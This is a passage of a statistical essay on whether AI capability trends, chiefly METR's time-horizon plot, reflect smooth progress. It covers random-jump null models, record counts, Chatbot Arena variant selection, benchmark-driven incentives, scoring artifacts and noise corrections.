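B is the number of simulated histories, M_b is the statistic in history b, μ is the average of M_b over all histories, and M_obs is the statistic in the real data. The p-value, p, is the share of simulated histories in which M_b is at least as far from μ as M_obs is. With 10,000 histories, a p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002. A small p-value is evidence against the null process, but a large one means only that this statistic can't rule it out.

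### Twelve doublings in random jumps

Time horizons rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, or about 12 doublings in six and a half years. Suppose all of the rise came in equal jumps at random times, with L jumps expected in total. We can work out the typical R-squared for this process by hand.

Let time run from 0 to 1, and let each jump equal *a* doublings, with *aL* = 12. By time *t*, the number of jumps has mean and variance *Lt*. The base-2 logarithm of the horizon is therefore a straight line that rises by *aL*, plus a random walk whose variance reaches *a*²*L* by the end.

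Fitting a line removes the straight part and some of the random walk. Løvsletten (2016), in *Consistency of detrended fluctuation analysis*, derives how much of a random walk survives this. On average, the variance around the fitted line is 1/15 of the variance the walk has accumulated, or a²L/15 here. Before the fit, the straight part contributes a variance of (aL)²/12 and the random walk a²L/6. So

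1 − R² ≈ (a²L/15) / (a²L²/12 + a²L/6) = 0.8 / (L + 2)

The jump size a cancels, leaving R² ≈ 1 − 0.8/(L + 2). Ten jumps give an R² of about 0.93, 18 give 0.96, and about 38 give 0.98, the value Ge and colleagues report for METR's line.

This formula divides one average by another, which isn't the same as averaging R-squared over many histories. The difference is largest when there is no upward drift. The straight-line term is then zero, and the formula gives an R-squared of 0.60. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a trendless random walk on time gives an R-squared of around 0.44, whatever the length of the series. With ten or more upward jumps, the straight-line term accounts for most of the variance, and the two methods give much closer results.

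Results still vary widely from one history to the next. In the random-walk approximation, the residual variance around the line has a standard deviation of about 63% of its average. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how often a single history would reach METR's figure.

| Expected jumps | Size of each jump | Average wait | R² from the formula | Histories with R² of 0.98 or more |
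|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3-fold | 8 months | 0.93 | about 5% |
| 20 | 1.5-fold | 4 months | 0.96 | about 25% |
| 38 | 1.25-fold | 2 months | 0.98 | about 60% |

METR's R-squared is therefore fairly good evidence against a history of ten great leaps, but hardly any evidence against 20 sizeable ones. A history of 38 random improvements of 25% each would produce a plot like METR's more often than not. A company's researchers could experience such a history as long periods of frustration with an occasional success, and the plot would still be nearly straight.

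The formula assumes that models are released at even intervals. METR's were not, but this hardly changes the result. Of the 15 record-setting models that Ge and colleagues list, 12 came out in the last 40% of the period. Repeating the calculation with the listed release dates gives 1 − R² ≈ 0.70/(L + 1.8), so an R-squared of 0.98 needs 33 jumps instead of 38.

Unequal jumps matter more. If c is the standard deviation of the jump sizes divided by their mean, L in the formula becomes L/(1 + c²). When sizes follow an exponential distribution, c is 1, so it takes 76 jumps to look as smooth as 38 equal ones. Bursts, which seem to be common, have a similar effect because improvements that arrive together act as one large jump. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers records in nine settings, including superconductors, Formula 1 racing and 385 AI tasks. In all nine,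 most records came in short bursts separated by long periods without any.

Measurement error also counts against large jumps, because it accounts for some of the scatter in the real data. With 12 doublings of growth, an R-squared of 0.98 means that models typically fall half a doubling from the trend line. If testing error causes half of the variance around the line, jumps can cause only the other half, so the growth must be divided into nearly 80 equal jumps.

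The average growth rate is constant in all these histories, so a good match with the real plot is no evidence against a constant long-run rate. The simulation tests only whether progress was smooth. The average rate also doesn't determine the size or frequency of the jumps. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of self-accelerating AI progress in random steps, gives an example in which growth averages one doubling every 4.5 months. If that growth comes in tenfold jumps, the first doubling takes 15 months on average, because nothing happens until the first jump. An analyst who matches a null process to the real data therefore has to choose between matching the average rate and matching the average wait for a doubling, and should report which they chose.

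### No progress at all

At the other extreme, suppose that all the models METR tested were equally good and their scores differed only by luck. A plot of only the record-breaking scores would still rise, so the size of that rise is worth calculating.

In a series of independent random scores, the first is a record by definition. The second beats it half the time, and the third is the best so far a third of the time. In general the k-th score is a record with probability 1/k, because each of the first k is equally likely to be the highest. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) emphasises that this holds for any continuous distribution of scores. The expected number of records among 28 models is therefore

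1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28 = 3.9

METR's data, as Ge and colleagues describe them, had 15 record-setting models out of 28. *A Simple Randomized Estimator for Harmonic Numbers and Logarithms* (2017) shows that the record events are independent of one another, so their variances add up:

variance = Σ (1/k)(1 − 1/k) = 2.3

The standard deviation is about 1.5, which puts 15 records more than seven standard deviations above the average. The probability of at least 15 records is below one in nine million.

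METR may have tested other models without reporting them, or skipped models that looked weak, but equally good models still can't explain the 15 records. METR would have needed about 1.8 million of them to expect that many. Records would also have become rarer over time, with only 0.7 of the 3.9 expected among 28 models coming from the last 14.

The 2020 book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* applies the same count to financial returns. It finds that record losses occur about as often as they would in independent draws, but record gains exceed the expected number by more than 2.5 standard deviations.

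The size of the rise is just as hard to explain by luck. On average, the highest of 28 draws from a normal distribution is about two standard deviations above the mean. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, one of METR's least certain measurements, implies an error of about 0.9 doublings. If every model had an error that large, the best of 28 equally good models would appear about 1.9 doublings above the average, but the real data show 12. Luck could produce 12 only if the typical error were six doublings, a factor of 64.

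*Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) points out that the height of records depends on the distribution of scores, although the number of records does not. With an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal, the best of 28 scores is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, which is still only 2.7 doublings.

Selection from noise therefore can't have produced the growth on METR's plot. The models may still have improved unevenly, because a few dozen random jumps could have produced a curve that smooth.

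### Better statistics than R-squared

R-squared is a poor summary statistic because very different histories give the same value. Steady growth with a measurement error of half a doubling gives 0.98, and so do 38 random jumps with no measurement error. Three other statistics are more informative: the largest step as a share of the total rise, the tendency of the models to stay on one side of the line, and the change in slope between periods.

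The size of the largest step between consecutive models is a natural test of whether a few breakthroughs produced most of the gain. Fifteen evenly spaced models give 14 steps, each 7% of the total gain if growth is perfectly steady. If the gain comes from ten random jumps instead, two or three usually fall between the same two releases, so the largest step is typically 20–30% of the total.

A large step between record-setting models can also result from a long wait. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and GPT-4's, by Nguyen and Fithian's estimate, was four minutes. The horizon doubled 6.9 times in three steps, so at least one step was 2.3 doublings or more, about a fifth of the whole rise to GPT-5. But those three steps took four years, and steady doubling every 212 days would have produced seven doublings in that time. The simulated models should therefore have the real release dates. The simulation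 should also use METR's units, because difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes, so an ordinary improvement can carry a model across that whole range.

Runs of consecutive models on one side of the trend line help to distinguish jumps from measurement error. Errors in separate measurements are mostly unrelated, so a model above the line is about as likely to be followed by one below it as by another above it. A jump lifts every later model, which makes long runs more likely. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that a random walk swings around its fitted line in long waves that look like a cycle, with a typical period of 0.83 of the sample. In a plot covering six and a half years, the typical wave would last about five and a half years and could easily be mistaken for a slow era followed by a fast one.

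The Durbin–Watson statistic measures this tendency:

d = Σ(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)² / Σeᵢ²

Here eᵢ is the distance of model i from the line. Independent errors give a Durbin–Watson statistic near 2, and long runs on one side of the line give a much lower one. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, found this statistic more useful than standard F tests of a trend's statistical significance, which do not adequately separate a real trend from a random walk.

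The table gives approximate typical values for 15 evenly spaced models and 12 doublings of growth.

| Simulated history | R² | Largest step | Durbin–Watson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, error of half a doubling | 0.98 | 17% | 2.1 |
| 38 random jumps, no error | 0.98 | 16% | 0.9 |
| 10 random jumps, no error | 0.93 | 20–30% | 0.9 |

The Durbin–Watson statistic distinguishes the first two histories, but R-squared and the largest step do not. The last two have the same Durbin–Watson value but differ in their largest step. An analyst therefore needs at least two statistics and has to choose them before looking at the real data, because with a dozen to choose from, one will probably look unusual by chance.

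The third statistic, the change in slope, bears directly on claims of acceleration. Suppose an analyst splits a history of 38 expected jumps into halves and fits a line to each. With about 19 jumps in each half, each slope is uncertain by about 25%. Even if the average rate never changed, the two slopes would differ by a factor of two or more about one time in 20. With only ten expected jumps in the whole history, they would differ by that much about one time in three.

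METR's original doubling time of 212 days is about 1.7 times as long as the later figure of four months. If these doubling times came from two equal halves of a 38-jump history, chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. An analyst who chose the dividing date after seeing the plot would find such differences more often. The evidence for acceleration is stronger than this comparison suggests because it includes later models and other measures.

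Li and colleagues calculate how many jumps it takes to tell steady progress from accelerating progress in the best possible case, where the observer sees every jump and knows the original rate. If each jump raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, the number needed for a 5% error rate is approximately

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

In Li and colleagues' illustration, every doubling of ability makes further jumps arrive about 31% faster. Detecting this acceleration takes about eight jumps if each one doubles ability. If each jump is a 25% improvement, it takes about 16, but those amount to only five doublings. The acceleration can therefore be detected after less total progress when the jumps are smaller. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that an observer who has to estimate the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many jumps. Detection is even harder in practice, because observers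 see only a handful of released models, not the separate improvements inside them.

### Can a simulation with free settings reproduce anything?

The main objection to this kind of argument is that the analyst invents the null process. If ten jumps don't look smooth enough, the analyst can try 20 or 38. An analyst who can adjust the number of jumps, their sizes, the bursts, the measurement error and the plotting rule can probably match any curve, so a match doesn't show that the real process is irregular.

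The shape chosen for a curve can greatly affect how well it fits. Ge and colleagues tried three shapes for the two parts of their curve, which multiplies a base ability by a boost from reasoning. METR's simple exponential had an average squared error of 340. The two-part curve's error was 204 with S-curves, 512 with flexible splines and 2,875 with exponentials, which is more than eight times METR's.

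The objection is less serious for some conclusions than for others. The calculation with equally good models has almost nothing to adjust, because the expected number of records is the same for every continuous distribution. One plausible irregular process with a high R-squared is enough to show that R-squared is weak evidence of smooth progress. The objection is much stronger against the claim that AI really did advance in 38 jumps. Researchers need some safeguards before making that claim or deciding which irregular histories are plausible.

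One option is to fix the simulation's settings from independent evidence. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) describes a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and August 2026, 92 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 0.665 minutes, or about six halvings. Only six records cut the time by more than 20%, and five of those were among the first 12.

Cutting the time by 20% makes training 25% faster, which is the size of each jump in the 38-jump history. Steps that large were rare in the contest, and dozens of smaller ones produced much of the speedup. But the six large steps together contributed more than 30% of the total on a logarithmic scale, so equal jumps would describe the contest poorly. This supports a null process with many unequal jumps. It is only indirect evidence about time horizons, because training speed is one ingredient of progress and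 a company can put many small improvements into a single release.

A second safeguard is to check the simulation against features of the data that were not used to choose its settings. Figures from M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) can demonstrate this on a small scale. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* tracked the best available specifications of electronic components, such as memory speed, and defined a substantial advance as a gain of more than about 26% between observations. In the main sample, 77.8% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, an average of 79.3% of the gain came in the first year.

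Equal jumps arriving at random, on average once every four years, could produce figures like these, which seem to describe sudden breakthroughs followed by stagnation. At that rate, the chance of a year with no jump is e^(−0.25), or 78%, so 78% of episodes last one year. The rate was chosen to match that percentage, so the agreement is expected. The same rate also implies, with no further adjustment, that the first year's share of a three-year gain averages 79%.

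The figures can be explained without assuming that breakthroughs tend to be followed by quiet years. Each three-year period starts with an advance by definition, which guarantees the first year a large share. Real advances vary in size, and some fall below the threshold. A proper simulation would include both, so the match could still be partly luck.

The most demanding check of a model is whether it predicts new data. In Yin and Wang's model, each attempt either starts afresh or refines one component of the best existing solution, and the only setting is the proportion of the two. The model reproduces the bursts. It also reproduces the way records accumulate, which in the real data is faster than independent draws would allow but slower than a constant rate per attempt. These main results barely depend on the setting, so there was little to tune. However, Yin and Wang had seen the patterns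 before they built the model, so the result is closer to fitting known data than to predicting new data.

Yin and Wang then tested two further consequences of the model. First, records should come faster when people can see the best solution, because they can refine it. In programming competitions, the phases with open solutions produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed ones. Second, in closed competitions the current record-holder should keep setting records while everyone else's chances fall steeply, and the data showed this pattern. These results are better evidence for the model than the original match. But Yin and Wang count attempts rather than months, and the model describes how often records are set, not how much each one adds, so it can't directly explain a constant doubling time.

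The same kind of test can be applied to the jump history for METR's plot. At a constant rate of 38 jumps in six and a half years, we would expect about three jumps, or roughly 0.9 doublings, in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The measured horizon rose by 2.4 doublings, the equivalent of nearly eight jumps. If the measurements were exact, a constant-rate process would produce at least eight jumps only about 1% of the time. But the measurement of Opus 4.6's horizon alone has a typical error of 0.9 doublings. With that error included, the rise is about 1.4 standard deviations above the prediction, and a rise at least that large would happen roughly one time in 12. Leaving measurement error out of the simulation would therefore make the evidence against a constant rate look much stronger than it is.

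Finally, researchers need to check that the method can recognise smooth growth. If simulated steady growth with realistic errors comes out as "consistent with random jumps" every time, then getting that result from the real data doesn't help show whether the growth was smooth. *The H-IAR Model for Irregular Multispectral Time Series* (2026), a study of satellite data on forests, does this kind of check by generating artificial series with known settings, sampling them at irregular intervals like the real ones, and testing whether the analysis recovers those settings.

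For 15 models, R-squared would fail this check and the Durbin–Watson statistic would do better. Steady growth with independent errors gives a value below about 1.35 only one time in 20, while histories made of jumps average 0.9. Some jump histories will still score above 1.35 and pass as smooth. Models released close together tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so their errors are correlated and they fall on the same side of the trend line even if progress was steady. Unless the simulated smooth histories include these correlated errors, the test will also detect jumps that never happened.

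## Published simulations of selection, scoring and measurement error

In most published simulations, researchers change one part of a real measuring procedure and see how the results differ. Their aim is narrower than that of the null-process simulations, in which the analyst invents a whole history of progress and then measures it. A change to the procedure can affect the level of a trend (every model moves up or down together), its rate (newer models move more than older ones) or its smoothness (the models scatter more or less around the line). A large error in the level can leave the doubling time unchanged, so we can't judge how much an error matters by its size.

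### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, which rates models from users' votes between pairs of answers, has let companies test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

To estimate the advantage, they simulated a family of variants whose average ability was fixed at a rating of 1,200, generated votes for up to 50 of them, and recorded the highest estimated rating. With 20 variants, the highest estimated rating was about 50 points above what a single submission would get. A model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of its comparisons.

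LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain much lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the site's operators simulated repeated submissions of identical models, starting from real Arena data. They were replying to an earlier version of the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which showed a gain of about 100 points, and objected that this result depended entirely on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed.

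The two sides were mostly measuring different things. If the variants' ratings follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is

gain = m√(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

Here m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 2.25 for 50 variants. σ_true is the spread of the variants' real abilities, and σ_noise is the error from the limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues' formula gives that error as 347/√n points for n votes, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The table divides the gain into real ability and luck.

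| 50 variants, 3,000 votes each | Total gain | Real ability | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical variants | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Real abilities with a spread of 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

For identical variants, the gain of 14 points is close to the operators' 11. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 because they approximate m by √(2 ln N), which is too high for 50 variants. When the variants differ, the gain is much larger, but luck accounts for a smaller share of it because the winner is usually a better model.

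Chatbot Arena's operators argue that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair defence of the published rating, but "best" here means best at winning Arena votes. Singh and colleagues found that this can be a narrow skill. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, hardly changed, going from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that the first test doesn't represent the Arena itself, because it has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

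Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The operators correctly called this ordinary noise, since the difference is about 1.1 standard errors. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors, which is more likely to be real.

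Private testing mainly affects the level of a trend. If every company always picks the best of 27 variants, all the ratings are too high by a similar amount and the growth rate is still right. The growth rate is wrong only while the number of variants increases, and further increases soon have less effect. With a total spread of 21 points, going from one variant to 27 adds about 42 points, but doubling that to 54 adds only about six more.

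Publishing only the best-scoring variant also makes the trend smoother, because the company discards the low scores. The best of 27 variants varies only about half as much from one release to the next as a single variant would. A smooth series of published ratings can therefore come from a fairly erratic development process.

Luck is the easiest part to remove. If a company tested more than ten variants at once, the operators plan to mark the model's rating as provisional until it has received 2,000 votes after release. Pooling those votes with the original 3,000 would cut the 14 points of luck to about nine, while counting only the new votes would remove them immediately.

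### A frontier that can only rise

M'Hamdi and Jeong studied selection in a market, using catalogue records of about 1.74 million electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, they took the 99th percentile of each year's products (or the first percentile, where lower is better) and defined the frontier as the best of these values so far. Using a percentile protects against a single outlier, but taking the best value so far means the frontier can never fall.

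This frontier rises even if nothing improves, as a plot of record scores does. If a capability is constant but its yearly value varies by 12% through chance differences in which products appear, the frontier will on average be about 18% above the true level after eight years.

The same rule can also make steady progress look like a series of leaps. In this example, true capability rises by one unit a year, and the errors add up to zero.

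| Year | True value | Error | Measured value | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | −2 | 4 | 7 |

The last column appears to show three years of stagnation, a breakthrough and another pause, but none of these happened. M'Hamdi and Jeong's 26% threshold for a substantial advance excludes many small chance records but would not exclude a step like the one in year 5. Their finding that gains are concentrated in single years could therefore partly result from how they define the frontier.

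A frontier also describes very few products. For the median capability, only 1.46% of the records reached at least 75% of the frontier value. For a larger set of 204 capabilities, the researchers forecast the next advance from four measures of the frontier's history. Adding 20 measures of the products, manufacturers and competition behind the frontier did not improve the forecasts. A record series may therefore be adequate for forecasting later records, even though it gives a poor picture of typical products.

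*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the AI industry using the best-so-far rule. In every round, an evaluator measures each company's models with some random error, and the published score changes only if the new measurement is higher. The researchers chose this rule to imitate how companies report results.

Reporting the best of repeated measurements could inflate a real benchmark score by several points. With 500 independent tasks and a true success rate of 50%, one measurement has a standard error of 2.2 points. The best of ten measurements of an unchanged model is on average 3.4 points too high, and the best of 40 is 4.8 points too high. Each added measurement raises the expected best score by less, so repeated testing exaggerates growth most at the start.

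### Companies that follow the benchmarks

Dave and colleagues built their simulation mainly to study what happens when companies respond to benchmark scores. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month, with six AI companies, four types of funder, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of consumers. Each company has six abilities, such as coding, safety and communication. Every benchmark and every group of consumers gives these abilities particular weights. In some runs, language models determine how the companies, funders and regulator allocate their resources, while in others fixed rules do.

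On average, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do. Companies gradually learn which investments raise their scores, so their scores can improve faster than their products. Consumers' satisfaction depends on the companies' true abilities. The researchers measure the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match that benchmark.

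A simpler case shows how this changes a trend. Suppose a company can add ten points of ability a year, divided between coding and communication. Coding has a weight of 70% in a benchmark's score, but consumers give it a weight of 30%.

| Where the ten points go | Benchmark gain per year | Gain for consumers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half to each | 5 | 5 |
| All to coding | 7 | 3 |

Concentrating on coding makes the benchmark rise 40% faster and the benefit to consumers grow 40% more slowly. Both benchmark trends are perfectly smooth, so neither R-squared nor the Durbin–Watson statistic would reveal this artifact in the rate.

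Dave and colleagues used the simulation to test one remedy, keeping a benchmark's tasks and weights private. The gap between scores and satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few, because withholding tasks also changed which abilities earned credit. So private tasks don't automatically make a score more representative, since a private coding test still rewards companies that neglect communication.

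The simulation is weak evidence of how large the gap is in the real industry, because the researchers set the consumers' weights by hand and acknowledge that the simulation's structure partly defines the gap. They present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. It shows that ordinary competition could produce the gap without any company deliberately cheating, but measuring the real gap requires data on how useful people find AI models.

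### Does METR's formula guarantee a straight line?

*How to game the METR plot*, which points out how few of METR's tasks take between one and four hours, also makes the more radical claim that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's method. METR assumes a logistic relationship between task length and success, and it mostly adds models that it expects to beat the earlier ones. Developers are also training their models for tasks like METR's. According to the post, these conditions make a new model that solves one more task almost certain to continue the trend.

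As evidence, the post reconstructs the horizons from each model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks the model solved and fixing the slope β at 0.7 for every model. The exponential trend still appears.

The reconstruction works for a simple reason. METR's original tasks range from one second to about 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks. That agrees with Lewis's finding that the horizon roughly doubles with every six percentage points of tasks solved. As an approximation,

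h = 1 second × 2^(A/6)

where A is the percentage of tasks solved. The horizon is therefore largely accuracy on a different scale, as the post says. But the formula contains no dates, so it can't determine how A changes over time. Here are three possible histories with the same start and end.

| Year | Steady gains | Slowing gains | One leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% (1 min) | 36% (1 min) | 36% (1 min) |
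| 1 | 48% (4 min) | 54% (9 min) | 36% (1 min) |
| 2 | 60% (17 min) | 66% (34 min) | 36% (1 min) |
| 3 | 72% (68 min) | 72% (68 min) | 72% (68 min) |

Only the first history gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The second bends and the third is a single step, although the scoring is the same in all three. One reader objected in a reply to the post that whether a model continues the trend depends on when it solves the additional task.

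Solving one more task per model would not produce METR's 212-day doubling time. With 170 tasks, each doubling in task length covers about ten tasks, so one more success lengthens the horizon by roughly 7%. If new models came out every two months and each solved one more task than the last, the horizon would double about every 20 months. To match METR's figure, each model would have to solve about three more tasks than the last.

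The logistic curve isn't essential either. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same exponential trend and posted a deliberately crude straight-line fit as an example. Another reader noted that, if task lengths are evenly spread, one can skip the curve and look up the task length at the percentile that matches a model's accuracy. The reconstruction is therefore evidence against the idea that the logistic formula creates the trend, because it finds the same trend while using the formula much less.

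Part of the criticism still holds, because the result depends on how METR distributed its task lengths. If most tasks in the suite took between 20 and 30 hours, the same accuracy histories would produce very different time horizons.

The post also questioned whether success declines steadily with task length, since the relationship looked convincing only for tasks shorter than a minute. When a reader repeated the analysis without the very short tasks, average success fell by 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 for the full suite, but R-squared dropped from 0.83 to 0.51. The decline therefore doesn't depend on the very short tasks, although including them makes it look more regular than it is.

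METR once made a scoring mistake that affected the rate. Until March 2026, its fit penalized steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too shallow. METR found that this tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which makes a trend steeper. Correcting it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about 0.3 doublings. That is small compared with the whole rise, but more than two months of steady growth at the 212-day rate.

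The smooth line could also reflect several kinds of growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trends with different shapes to METR's data. They fit about equally well, with nearly identical calibration, but their forecasts differ greatly. Researchers who fit an exponential are therefore assuming a shape that is consistent with the data but not established by them.

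### When scoring made smooth progress look abrupt

An earlier dispute about AI capabilities concerned the opposite artifact, an apparent jump in ability. Around 2022, researchers reported that language models gained some abilities suddenly once they were large enough. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring often created the jump.

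Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is correct. If it gets each digit right with probability q, and errors are independent, its expected score is q¹⁰.

| Accuracy per digit | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per digit rises in fairly even steps, while the score for fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same models' arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, the improvement was much more gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest.

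The researchers then chose harsh scoring rules to make image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly too. This is strong evidence for an artifact because the models and their outputs stay fixed and only the scoring changes. It doesn't prove that every jump is an illusion. For someone who needs the whole answer to be right, going from 11% to 90% is a real and important change, even if the underlying skill improved gradually.

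In the same kind of test, METR's trend stayed exponential when researchers refitted the existing runs with different curves.

### Adding noise to find out what noise does

The simulations so far use exact task lengths, but METR's human times are far from exact. From tasks that several people completed, METR estimated that 80% of individual completion times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When an expert guesses the length, 80% of the guesses are within about a factor of four.

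The longest recorded task times tend to be overestimates, so random errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose the true lengths centre on one hour with a standard deviation of 2 on the natural-log scale, and an expert's guess has an error of about 1.05 on the same scale. A task with a guessed length of 16 hours would then typically take about nine, and a model that solved it would get credit for more work than it did.

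Nobody can remove the unknown errors, so METR's analyst added more and watched what happened. The method is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Multiply each task's length by a random factor, with a spread that matches the estimated error times an adjustable amount λ. For a task that n people completed, the variance of the factor's logarithm is λ × 0.78²/n. For a guessed length, it is λ × 1.05².
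2. Create 200 altered datasets for each value of λ, and recalculate the model's horizon in every one.
3. Fit the curve horizon(λ) = horizon(0) × e^(βλ), where β now measures how sensitive the horizon is to noise.
4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, which represents data with no error.

The models' successes and failures stayed fixed, as did the lengths of the very short tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the method reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. That implies a β of 0.45, so doubling the variance of the noise raises the measured horizon by 57% on average.

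Results varied widely around the average. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 95% range ran from no change to an increase of 150%. The last step also extends a curve into a region where no data can exist. Overall, METR estimates a reduction of about 30% for frontier models, but it can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

Encouragingly, different methods agree better after the correction. The table gives four estimates of the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected values for the last three follow from METR's percentage changes.

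| Success curve | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, with a small chance of failing any task | 11 h 13 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 8 h 21 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull curve | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The highest uncorrected estimate is 44% above the lowest, but after the correction the difference is 15%. Some of the apparent disagreement between curves therefore seems to come from how they respond to errors in task length. The closer agreement doesn't validate the correction, since all four corrected estimates rely on the same estimates of the noise.

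In a cruder check, METR also counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours. METR took this as a sign that its results aren't mainly due to gross overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths. But the evidence is limited, because any horizon beyond the longest task is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

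The noise affects the growth rate as well as the level, because it made little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. The size of the effect depends on how many models are in the fit, as it did when the public tasks were removed. Suppose again that each new model comes out four months after the last and has twice its horizon. Reducing only the newest model's horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes raises the fitted doubling time from 4 months to 5.2 with five models, but only to 4.1 with 15.

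### Errors that leave the doubling time alone

ErnestScribbler studied the same human times in November 2026, but also calculated how their uncertainty affects the doubling time. The reanalysis accounted for small numbers of attempts, people who failed and task lengths that were guessed. Like SIMEX, it did not change the models' results on the tasks.

The doubling time stayed within 10% even when the horizons moved by a factor of 2.3, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. Such an error is still very important for judging whether a model can do a day's work.

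Counting failed human attempts has nearly the same effect, because people who fail would presumably have needed longer to finish. Even if it raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and GPT-5's by 47%, the two ends of ErnestScribbler's range, it would add only 0.2 doublings to a total of about 12 and change the doubling time by less than 2%.

The reanalysis also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If that applies on a logarithmic scale, the interval for Opus 4.6 would grow from 5.3–66 hours to about 4.4–79 hours. Uncertainty about human times therefore adds fairly little to an interval that the choice of tasks had already made very wide.

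This doesn't contradict METR's 30% reduction for frontier models, which affects only the end of a long series. Together, the two analyses support using the chart to estimate the long-run doubling time, which is fairly robust, but not the latest model's horizon or the rate implied by the last two or three models.

The clearest threat to the doubling-time estimate is an error that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler gives the example of stronger people working on the harder tasks, which would compress the whole scale. Adding random noise to the simulation can't test for this, because the simulated errors are unrelated to who did which task.

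### How soon could an index detect an acceleration?

A method that is stable under small errors might also be slow to detect a real change. Ho and colleagues checked their capability index for this problem and concluded that it could detect a rapid acceleration. The usefulness of such a detector depends on how long it takes and how often it raises a false alarm.

A simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and one new leading model comes out each month. Every three months, an analyst averages how far the latest three models are above the old trend line and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a set number of standard errors. The table shows what happens if the growth rate suddenly doubles.

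| Error in each score | Alarm threshold | False alarm within a year, if nothing changes | Detected within 3 months | Detected within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 standard errors | 9% | 57% | over 99% |
| 2 points | 3 standard errors | 0.5% | 20% | over 99% |
| 4 points | 2 standard errors | 9% | 18% | 80% |

When scores are fairly accurate, the stricter threshold is clearly better for anyone who can wait six months, because it detects a doubling of the growth rate almost as reliably as the looser one and raises far fewer false alarms. When scores are less accurate, even the looser threshold fails to detect the doubling within six months in one in five cases.

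The alarm can't distinguish faster growth from a single jump. A jump of 4.7 points, with no change in the rate afterwards, would trigger the first version within three months about 98% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the old growth rate is known exactly and that the models' errors are independent. If the three models in each quarter were variants of one underlying model and shared the same error, averaging them would not reduce that error. An analyst who didn't realise this and used the first version would get at least one false alarm in about 41% of years, instead of 9%.
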